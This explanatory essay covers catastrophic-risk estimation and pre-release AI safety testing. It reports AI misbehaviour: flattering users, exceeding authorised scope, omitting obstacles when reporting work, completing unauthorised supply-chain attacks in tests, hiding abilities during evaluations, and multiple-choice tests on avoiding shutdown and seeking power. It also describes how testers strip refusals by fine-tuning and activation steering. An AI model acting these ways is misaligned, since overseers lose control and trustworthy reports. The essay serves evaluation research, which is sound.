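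In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, had decided to stop if the chance of catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. When he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that he did give her the figure and thought a risk of about that size was barely acceptable in wartime.

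In a later case, scientists had derived the numbers. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory started up, some people worried that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle of matter that would convert everything it touched until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also argued that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions in nature for billions of years. A CERN group used the rate at which stars explode to derive an upper limit of 2 in 100 million for the chance that RHIC would rapidly destroy the Earth during its planned ten years of operation. Another group, reporting on RHIC for Brookhaven, derived limits from the survival of the Moon. These limits depended on the group's assumptions, and in the first version of its paper the group described a limit of 1 in 10,000 as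 leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

Kent multiplied the limits by a world population of 6 billion. The CERN group's figure gives up to 120 expected deaths, and the highest of the Brookhaven group's revised figures, 1 in 100,000, gives up to 60,000. He argued that nobody would have permitted RHIC to run if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that by ordinary standards of risk analysis a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of lives. The leader of the CERN panel called this multiplication "absurd". The Brookhaven group withdrew its reassuring descriptions after Kent's criticism, but as far as Kent knew, the laboratory did not seek authorisation again.

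The Moon argument also has a statistical weakness. Kent later noted that the Brookhaven limits correspond to an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime. At that level of risk, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of surviving, so its survival is poor evidence that the risk is lower. With no failures observed, a 95% upper bound on the risk would be about three times the Brookhaven limits.

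Kent criticised the claim that these limits were reassuring on their own. He did not dispute the theoretical arguments, and an upper limit is compatible with a true risk of zero. But arguments about physics can also be flawed. Ord and colleagues report that RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. Observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so the Earth's survival would look the same to them even if such disasters were common elsewhere. After this was corrected, the risk was still below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues also counted about 30 steps in the CERN group's paper. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error in the paper would be about 0.3%, far above the risk it reported.

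How low the limit should have been is more debatable. Under British radiation policy at the time, a yearly risk of killing about five people was acceptable only up to one in a million. Kent scaled this to the world's population and got a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or about 10⁻²² if future generations are counted. Critics replied that he had counted the experiment's possible harms but not its benefits. He accepted this in part, but answered that the physicists had called the risk negligible, and benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible. He advised agreeing on an acceptable limit before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and involving experts who have no stake in it.

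### A Compton figure for AI

Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three students have since proposed that AI companies follow Compton's supposed example by calculating a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The proposal concerns artificial superintelligence, a theoretical system that exceeds human intelligence in every respect, so a low figure would not show that releasing a less capable model is safe. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would pose a threat, and that he hopes a standard method used by several companies would create political pressure for safety.

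The history of the original number is a reason for caution. Accounts disagree even about its size. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it escaping human control*, a May 2025 press report on the proposal, gives Compton's limit as one in three million, about a ninth of the figure in Kent's account. More seriously, the Los Alamos physicists did not derive a probability, even though they could rely on measured nuclear reactions and well-tested laws. No theory of comparable quality predicts what a superintelligent system would do. A company would have to fill the gap with its own judgements, and a precise result could hide how much it depended on them.

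*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against the launch even though they had no large statistical trials to rely on. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities from experts, and they cannot avoid this when doing nothing is also an option. This justifies making an estimate, but not treating it as precise. A rough figure may be enough to decide, since a company that accepts at most a one-in-a-million risk does not need to know whether the true figure is 1% or 90%.

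*Big Bang, Low Bar* also considers the worry that if tiny probabilities count whenever the possible harm is large enough, someone could forbid almost any activity by imagining a terrible enough result. It replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. Those claims may be wrong, but Tegmark's proposal would at least require companies to show how they calculate their own estimates. The proposal would be more useful if companies also followed Kent's advice and published their limit before calculating the risk, because they then couldn't adjust the limit to fit the answer.

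### What waiting is worth

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, including two members of the passenger's family. The passenger can refuse without a record of similar jumps because, with 40 years left to live, they would give up almost five months of expected life to save five minutes.

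Waiting is an easy choice when it has little downside and removes the danger completely. A developer usually gives up more by waiting and gets less certainty in return. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, worked out the general principle in 1974. If a decision-maker expects to learn something relevant, an irreversible option has a hidden drawback, because choosing it now means losing the chance to use that information. This holds even for someone who isn't averse to risk.

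Suppose a release has a 95% chance of gaining 100 units of benefit. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case an irreversible release loses 1,000, but a reversible one loses only 50 because the developer withdraws the model in time. Waiting costs 10 and reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous, so the developer can release it only if it is safe. The expected values are:

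- irreversible release now: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45
- reversible release now: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 = 92.5
- waiting: 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85

The developer should wait if the release is irreversible and go ahead if it is reversible, even though the model, its benefits and the probability of danger are the same in both cases. The information gained by waiting is worth 50 units for the irreversible release and only 2.5 for the reversible one. The delay itself loses 10 units, so waiting gains more than it loses only when the release is irreversible.

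If the developer learns nothing by waiting, it loses 10 and then faces the same gamble. The value of waiting falls from 85 to 35, which is less than the 45 from releasing at once. Without new information, then, the developer should release either immediately or never. Here it should release immediately, since never releasing is worth zero. If the possible loss were 2,000, the release would be worth −5, and the developer should never make it.

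Most delays fall in between. Suppose the tests run during the delay would expose a dangerous model with probability *q* and never raise a false alarm. Waiting is then worth 35 + 50*q*, which exceeds the 45 from releasing now if *q* is above 20%. If the tests also wrongly flagged a tenth of safe models as dangerous, the developer would lose 9.5 units of benefit, and *q* would have to exceed 39%. A developer that announces a delay should therefore be able to say what result would change its decision. Running a new experiment or giving a small group access might produce such a result, but repeating old tests for a month would do little.

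A delay can be useful even if the developer learns nothing from it, as long as other people use the time to reduce the danger. If software owners repaired enough weaknesses to cut the probability of the bad outcome from 5% to 3%, waiting would be worth 57. But delay can also do permanent harm, for instance to patients who would have benefited from a medical discovery, and a competitor may release a similar model in the meantime. The cost of waiting should include these effects, so it may be higher than 10.

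Kent thought that RHIC's managers had missed an opportunity of this kind. He believed that more theoretical research, perhaps with some cautious early experiments, could almost certainly have lowered the risk limits a great deal before the full run.

### Many small trials within one attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that humanity will get only one real attempt at building a superintelligence safely. People often answer that developers can experiment on weaker systems first. In 2026 he agreed that they can, but replied that a project can contain many repeatable trials and still be one-shot as a whole. For example, a shoe company can make a hundred bad shoes and improve each time, but if the money runs out, the company is finished.

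He took several examples from engineering. NASA's engineers designed the Viking 1 Mars lander so that they could repair its software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to improve its battery management. The update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the lander's antenna, so they lost contact permanently and could not send a correction. NASA also lost contact with a later probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours had leaked and collected in its pipes over 11 months in space, a combination of conditions that engineers could not fully reproduce on the ground.

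Superintelligence is harder still, according to Yudkowsky, because humanity can survive only experiments on systems that are unable to destroy it. A system that reasons well would also know that it lacked this ability. He compares such experiments to testing whether somebody can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten. The borrower may return the ten dollars because stealing so little would be foolish, so the test would give no evidence of what they would do with a billion.

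Three researchers objected to an earlier version of the argument, which Yudkowsky published in 2022. Paul Christiano expected researchers to learn a lot about alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) from experiments and trial and error, so they could use more traditional research and development methods. Sam Marks thought that talk of a first critical try played down the attempts that are not critical. AI systems might start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to catch and correct the behaviour. Joe Carlsmith likewise pointed out that people can learn from failures that don't end in extinction, including failed attempts by AI systems to take control.

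The disagreement between Yudkowsky and the three replies is about how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems will still apply to a system powerful enough to make failure final. Yudkowsky does not deny that researchers can learn something from weaker systems, and none of the replies requires a second chance after extinction. Marks's point would matter a great deal if dangerous behaviour appears early and in a clumsy form, because researchers could then study the same problem they will face later. If the behaviour appears only when a system is likely to succeed, a long series of harmless failures would be poor preparation.

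In the waiting example, this is a disagreement about *q*, the chance that earlier trials expose a dangerous system. With a possible loss of 1,000, a *q* of 20% was enough to make waiting worthwhile. If the loss is a million instead, going ahead after clean tests has a positive expected value only if *q* is above about 99.8%, because even a small chance of an undetected danger outweighs a gain of 100. Earlier trials could therefore be well worth running and still not justify the final step, so showing that they teach a lot is not enough to answer Yudkowsky. His point that the last attempt is unique doesn't establish that they teach too little, since one side still wins a war in which each army has only one chance.

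Most releases of frontier models are not one-shot in his sense. A developer that publishes weights can never withdraw them, but if the harm is limited, it can make a different decision about its next model. Researchers could also test how well lessons carry over between generations of models by predicting how a safety method will work on the next generation, publishing the prediction and comparing it with the result. A good record would support Christiano's optimism about steps of similar size, though the record would include only failures that people had survived.

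## Controlled tests before release

A controlled test puts a model in a situation testers designed, so they can watch what it does and repeat the test on other models. Developers mainly use four kinds before a release: capability tests, attacks by experts, uplift trials, and worst-case tests of a model they have altered as a hostile user might.

### Capability tests and attacks by experts

In a capability test, testers score a model's answers to a set of tasks. Many of the tasks, such as finding the mistake in an ordinary laboratory procedure, are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test for abilities that specialists consider bottlenecks, meaning that most would-be attackers lack them. If the model does poorly, the developer can argue that the bottleneck would remain even if everybody had the model. The argument fails if the specialists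 picked the wrong bottleneck, or if an attacker can get the missing skill from a second model.

A model can also score low because it refuses questions it could answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the release version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused them all. A copy that OpenAI trained to comply and to be better at biology scored higher than human experts. Developers therefore keep versions that rarely refuse, purely for testing.

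A high score on a biology test shows that a model can answer questions written by people who knew what to ask, but not that a beginner could get the same help and act on it. By early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but it was unclear whether this would help a novice in a laboratory. Still, companies could no longer cite below-expert scores as evidence that the danger was low once models had overtaken experts on most biology tests.

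Experts can also attack a model, which developers call red-teaming. They might try to persuade it to answer requests it should refuse, or trick an agent into exceeding its permissions. If an attack succeeds, the developer can fix the weakness and try the same attack again. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% still worked, and even a 100% refusal rate would support claims only about attackers with similar skill, time and access.

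Experts sometimes notice a problem that they can't measure, and the developer has to decide how much weight to give their impression. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, even though some expert testers had raised concerns about it. The update flattered users excessively, and OpenAI withdrew it three days later, according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI could withdraw the update because it hosted the model.

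### Whether novices do better with a model

An uplift trial compares how people perform with and without AI help on a task relevant to causing harm. Unlike a capability test, it measures whether people can make use of the model's capabilities. If the group with AI does much better, that is direct evidence that the model helps people like the participants. If the groups do equally well, the developer can claim that any benefit is small, provided the trial was large enough to detect one.

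*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

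The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed even a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the rate without AI was only 6.6%. At that rate, they calculate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. It would have missed a tripling of the odds more than a quarter of the time.

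The researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this type by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range, and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. At the low end, AI would reduce the chance of success by about a quarter, and at the high end it would multiply it by more than two and a half. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a result on the measure they had announced beforehand.

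Whether a factor of 2.62 would be a material effect depends on how many people attempt an attack and how likely they are to succeed without AI. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 1% a year. If the trial's figures applied to the whole project, AI would change that to between 0.74% and 2.6%. That range runs from a slight reduction in risk to an extra 1.6 percentage points of catastrophic risk every year, so the trial neither shows a material effect nor rules one out.

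Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group. Someone with more than eight weeks might turn that progress into success. But the models often gave the AI group wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

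The organisers also made the task easier than a real attack by supplying a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. A motivated person might get more help from the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

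By the time a trial like this ends, its results may no longer apply to the models on the market. In a post for METR, one of the people who ran the trial notes that four new frontier models appeared while it was under way. Participants got access to two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, partway through, the second in the final week. The mix of models tested was therefore out of date before anyone could have repeated the trial. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it, but preparing and running this trial took a team of four more than a year.

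The METR post proposes large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests run on each model are reliable. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is in the same range as leading biology benchmarks, and adding another model would cost little once a team had recruited the participants. The post states that this plan depends on developers being able to reverse their releases to a meaningful degree. If a trial finds that a hosted model is more dangerous than expected, the developer can tighten its safeguards. With open weights, the developer would have to finish the trial before releasing them.

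Even regular trials of novices would leave out people who already have training. METR's author expects trials with expert teams to be much harder, because experts are harder to recruit and an attempt to design something new can't be judged against an established procedure.

### Testing the model an attacker would make

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues examined how dangerous a hostile user could make it. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the release version refused dangerous requests, but refusal rates are of limited use when anyone can retrain the model. The researchers therefore made their own altered versions, removing the refusals and then trying to make the model as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but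 could not build such a model from scratch.

OpenAI wanted to know whether the altered model would reach "High" capability, a threshold in the company's safety policy. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI also assessed marginal risk, or whether the release would noticeably advance what people could already do with open models. It compared the altered model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and its own o3, a closed model it had rated below High.

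In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1. In hacking, the extra training made little difference, and every version scored below o3. None of the models could break into the simulated computer networks without hints. According to OpenAI's model card, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High. OpenAI then released the model.

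If the worst-case test had produced a dangerous model, the result would have been hard to dispute, because OpenAI would have built that model itself. The reassuring result depends on more assumptions. OpenAI inferred that gpt-oss was below High partly because it was weaker than o3, so any mistake in o3's rating would also affect the rating of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues list several other reasons they may have underestimated the danger, including small training sets and simple tools. However, they altered gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models they compared it with, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them. They also warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one adds only a little to the last.

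METR (2025) reviewed the methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR was satisfied with the response to five of its six most urgent points. The exception was its request for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI first described the rating as a holistic judgement. It then said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. Without the thresholds, an outsider can check the scores but not the conclusion OpenAI drew from them.

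The review had limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its post. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an earlier draft of the study, though it says it did not change its conclusions. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out in 14 working days. It also did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or what might happen if someone with more money than the imagined attacker retrained the model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model for legitimate reasons and publishes the result for others to build on.

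Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would use their approach. Two papers from 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite their 2025 study, but the citations don't show that any developer repeated it before publishing weights in 2026. The 2025 result can't replace a new study, because it concerns one model and compares it with others from the same summer. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might eventually reach High.

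### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reported that the model was worse than its predecessor in both respects. It would continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. It was also less likely to leave a task unfinished, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits.

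OpenAI could hold the model back without estimating how many users it would harm, because it had seen the model behave in a way it considered unacceptable and it could wait. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to look for the cause and continue refining the underlying model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. A developer can reverse a decision to hold back a model, so it can reasonably make that decision on weaker evidence than it would need for publishing weights.

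Tests can also give stronger evidence of danger than of safety. One successful attack proves that an attack is possible, but testers would have to try every way of using the model to prove that none is. In the waiting example above, releasing a safe model gains 100 units and releasing a dangerous one loses 1,000, so release is worthwhile if the chance of danger, 5% in that example, is below about 9%. Suppose the developer runs a test with a 36% chance of exposing a dangerous model, like the biology trial's chance of detecting doubled odds, and a 5% chance of flagging a safe one. If the model fails, the probability that it is dangerous rises from 5% to 27%, and the developer should hold it back. If it passes, the probability falls only to 3.4%.

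If the possible loss is 1,000, the developer can launch after a pass lowers the chance of danger from 5% to 3.4%, but it would have launched at 5% anyway. If the possible loss is a million, release is worthwhile only when the chance of danger is below about 0.01%, and 3.4% is more than 300 times that. A failure would justify holding the model back in both cases. As the earlier calculation showed, a pass could justify launching at the larger loss only if the test almost never missed a dangerous model.

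However, a bad test result does not force a developer to withhold a model. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, Britain's AI Security Institute tested it in simulated hacking exercises. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, getting malicious code into software that others rely on. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra. The institute had tested the model without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that it might have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation (evaluation awareness).

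OpenAI's own safety overview described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. This need not contradict the institute's result, because the institute counted completed attacks, and a more capable model may complete more of the attacks it starts even if it starts fewer. But either result alone would have given a misleading picture of the model, so passing a single test of "staying in scope" is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations.

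When the standard for release is the previous model, passing can mean little, as GPT-6.2 Astra shows. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Problems with honest reporting were one of OpenAI's two reasons for rejecting GPT-6.1. The lapses in GPT-6.2 may be milder, but unless OpenAI publishes its standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the model met it or the company lowered it.

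### Upper limits on capability

Some critics think that testing can never establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model fails a task, someone else may get it to succeed with better instructions, tools or further training, and testers have no principled way to tell when they have drawn out everything it can do.

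In one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software weaknesses of a certain type. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better way of organising its work, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts. A developer who had treated 5% as the model's limit would have greatly underestimated what the same weights could do.

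The reply is that to rule out misuse, developers only need to know what attackers could get a model to do, not everything it could ever do. If testers have more skill, money and access than any likely attacker, and the model still falls well short of a dangerous level, the developer has a reason to believe that attackers will fall short too. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the testing effort to realistic adversaries and allowing for improvements in technique. Barnett and Thiergart accept a version of this argument for misuse, but doubt that current tests meet the condition.

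The claim is that the best score testers can obtain, plus the most that attackers could later add, is still below the dangerous level. The second figure is hard to choose. If a test is like the first one on GPT-4 Turbo, a margin of 10 points would be far too small, since the later gain was 66 points on the first attempt alone. The gpt-oss study gives more reason for confidence because the researchers had already tried hard. None of their additional methods raised the hacking score by more than four points. This suggests that they had exhausted the techniques they knew, but it cannot show how much a technique invented later would add.

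Repeated attempts also complicate the margin. Wallace and colleagues estimated that with 367 tries per problem, gpt-oss would solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker probing a live system would risk discovery long before the 367th try, but someone searching published code for weaknesses could make every attempt in private. A model can therefore be below the dangerous level for one kind of attack and above it for another.

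The reply also assumes that the model is not hiding its abilities. A system that deliberately performed badly in tests could later use abilities that no tester had seen. Barnett and Thiergart think that further training might bring out such abilities where humans can supply examples of the task, but not where the system has found a method that humans don't know. They therefore consider an upper bound much less plausible for a system acting on its own than for a tool used by humans.

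An upper bound of this sort also becomes outdated. The Frontier Model Forum notes that techniques often improve quickly after a release, and suggests treating test results as valid only for a limited period. The developer of a hosted model can test again before that period ends and restrict the model if the margin is gone. For an open-weight release, the margin would have to cover every improvement made for as long as people use the copies, and a test on the day of release cannot measure those improvements in advance.

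## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

A pass-or-fail test doesn't show how close a model came to failing. If two models each refuse all of 1,000 dangerous requests, both get the same zero-failure bound, 3 in 1,000. But the first may have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of complying with its riskiest request, and the second a 1 in a billion chance. A developer can look for that difference before release, because a model picks its words at random from probabilities that the developer can read or estimate.

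### How close each query comes to failing

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's answer shows a particular bad behaviour. Testers can estimate it by sending the same query many times and counting the bad answers, but with 100 answers per query they will usually miss a behaviour much rarer than 1 in 100.

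Testers can estimate far smaller probabilities by choosing one harmful answer in advance and calculating how likely the model is to write it. If the answer has three tokens (the small pieces of text in which a model writes), with probabilities of 10%, 1% and 50% as the model reaches each one, the probability of the whole answer is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. The calculation takes a single pass through the model. But many different sentences can reveal the same dangerous fact, so the probability of one sentence understates the risk.

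Small elicitation probabilities add up over many queries. A million queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a bad answer would produce about ten bad answers, even though none of the queries looks dangerous by itself. Jones and colleagues call the probability of at least one bad answer the aggregate risk. They also forecast the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among all *n* queries in a deployment. An attacker who finds that query can keep sending it until it works.

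### From the tested queries to the worst one in deployment

The worst of a million queries will probably not be among the 1,000 that a developer tests. Jones and colleagues estimate its elicitation probability from the pattern in the highest values they measured. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. According to this theory, the largest value in a big sample tends to follow one of three known distributions, whatever the details of the process that produced the sample. Jones and colleagues assume that it follows the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially.

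They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises with *p* but has no upper limit, so extending a line through the scores can never give a probability above 100%. They then rank the queries and keep the ten highest scores. For each, they estimate what share of all queries would score at least as high: about 1 in 1,000 for the top query out of 1,000, and about 1 in 100 for the tenth. If the Gumbel assumption holds, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line as the score rises:

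ln(share) ≈ *aψ* + *b*.

The method fits *a* and *b*, extends the line to a share of 1 in *n*, and converts the score at that point back into a probability.

The following example uses invented figures and two measured points instead of ten. Out of 1,000 test queries, the highest elicitation probability is 0.1% and the tenth highest is 0.01%.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
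|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 5.4% (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.29 to the score. No query the developer tested worked more than 0.1% of the time, but the developer should expect one among the next million to work about 6% of the time. This forecast depends heavily on the highest measurements. If the top value had been 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for a million queries would have been 15%. Fitting ten points makes the line steadier, but Jones and colleagues still found their forecasts sensitive to which queries were in the test.

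### How accurate the forecasts were

To study misuse, Jones and colleagues chose 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out a dangerous fact. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others to stand in for deployment. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

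The forecasts of worst-query risk came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of these misses would make no practical difference, because the probability that a model produces one exact sentence is usually tiny, and it hardly matters whether it is one in a trillion or one in a billion. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

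For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000 had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

A smaller experiment by Jones and colleagues measured something closer to what a developer needs to know. They sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key term, however the model phrased the answer. The average error in predicted worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, but the simulated deployments had at most 10,000 queries. When no test query produced the term more than half the time but some deployment query did, the method predicted this in 75% of cases.

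They also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose misaligned actions in 107 multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They used about 100,000 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. The average error was 5 percentage points, rising to 14 on questions where no tested prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. A model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it does when it has real tools.

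The largest of these forecasts covered 900 times as many queries as the test, just under three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would span six. Jones and colleagues consider this only a little more extrapolation because the line is on a logarithmic scale, but the line can bend beyond the three orders of magnitude over which it stayed straight.

The method can also fail much sooner on queries from real people. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because its error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts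 to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

An offensive first word is a much milder failure than help with a weapon, so errors in forecasting the more serious failure may differ in size. The direction of the errors is still worrying, because Jones and colleagues had found that their forecasts were usually too high. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast will be too low if the tail of the scores is heavier than the line implies, or if deployment contains a rare, risky type of query that the test missed. They propose retraining the model to make its tail straighter and the forecast more accurate. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error of a small model's forecasts by a factor of about three. They warn that a model trained against a risk score might lower the score without becoming safer.

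### Sampling from a worse version of the model

Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of a fixed sentence because sampling enough answers was too expensive. Importance sampling makes it cheaper. Testers draw answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration by giving each answer a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model.

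Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to some request once in 10,000 times, and the altered model gives the same harmful answer half the time. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Out of 1,000 answers from the altered model, about 500 are harmful. Their weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives about 0.0001, the correct probability. With 1,000 answers from the original model, the testers would have about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

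Angell and colleagues altered their models by activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it writes. They found the direction in which these signals differed between harmful and harmless requests, and partly removed it to weaken the refusals. An altered model that behaves too differently from the original gives erratic weights, so they blended the two models' token probabilities or let the original model finish an answer that the altered one had begun. They then searched for the settings with the least expected error.

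On the five small open-weight models, the method's estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in reply to ordinary questions, though the tests covered only 20 questions for each. The brute-force figures came from 10,000 answers per query, too few to confirm the much smaller probabilities that the method sometimes produces, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4.

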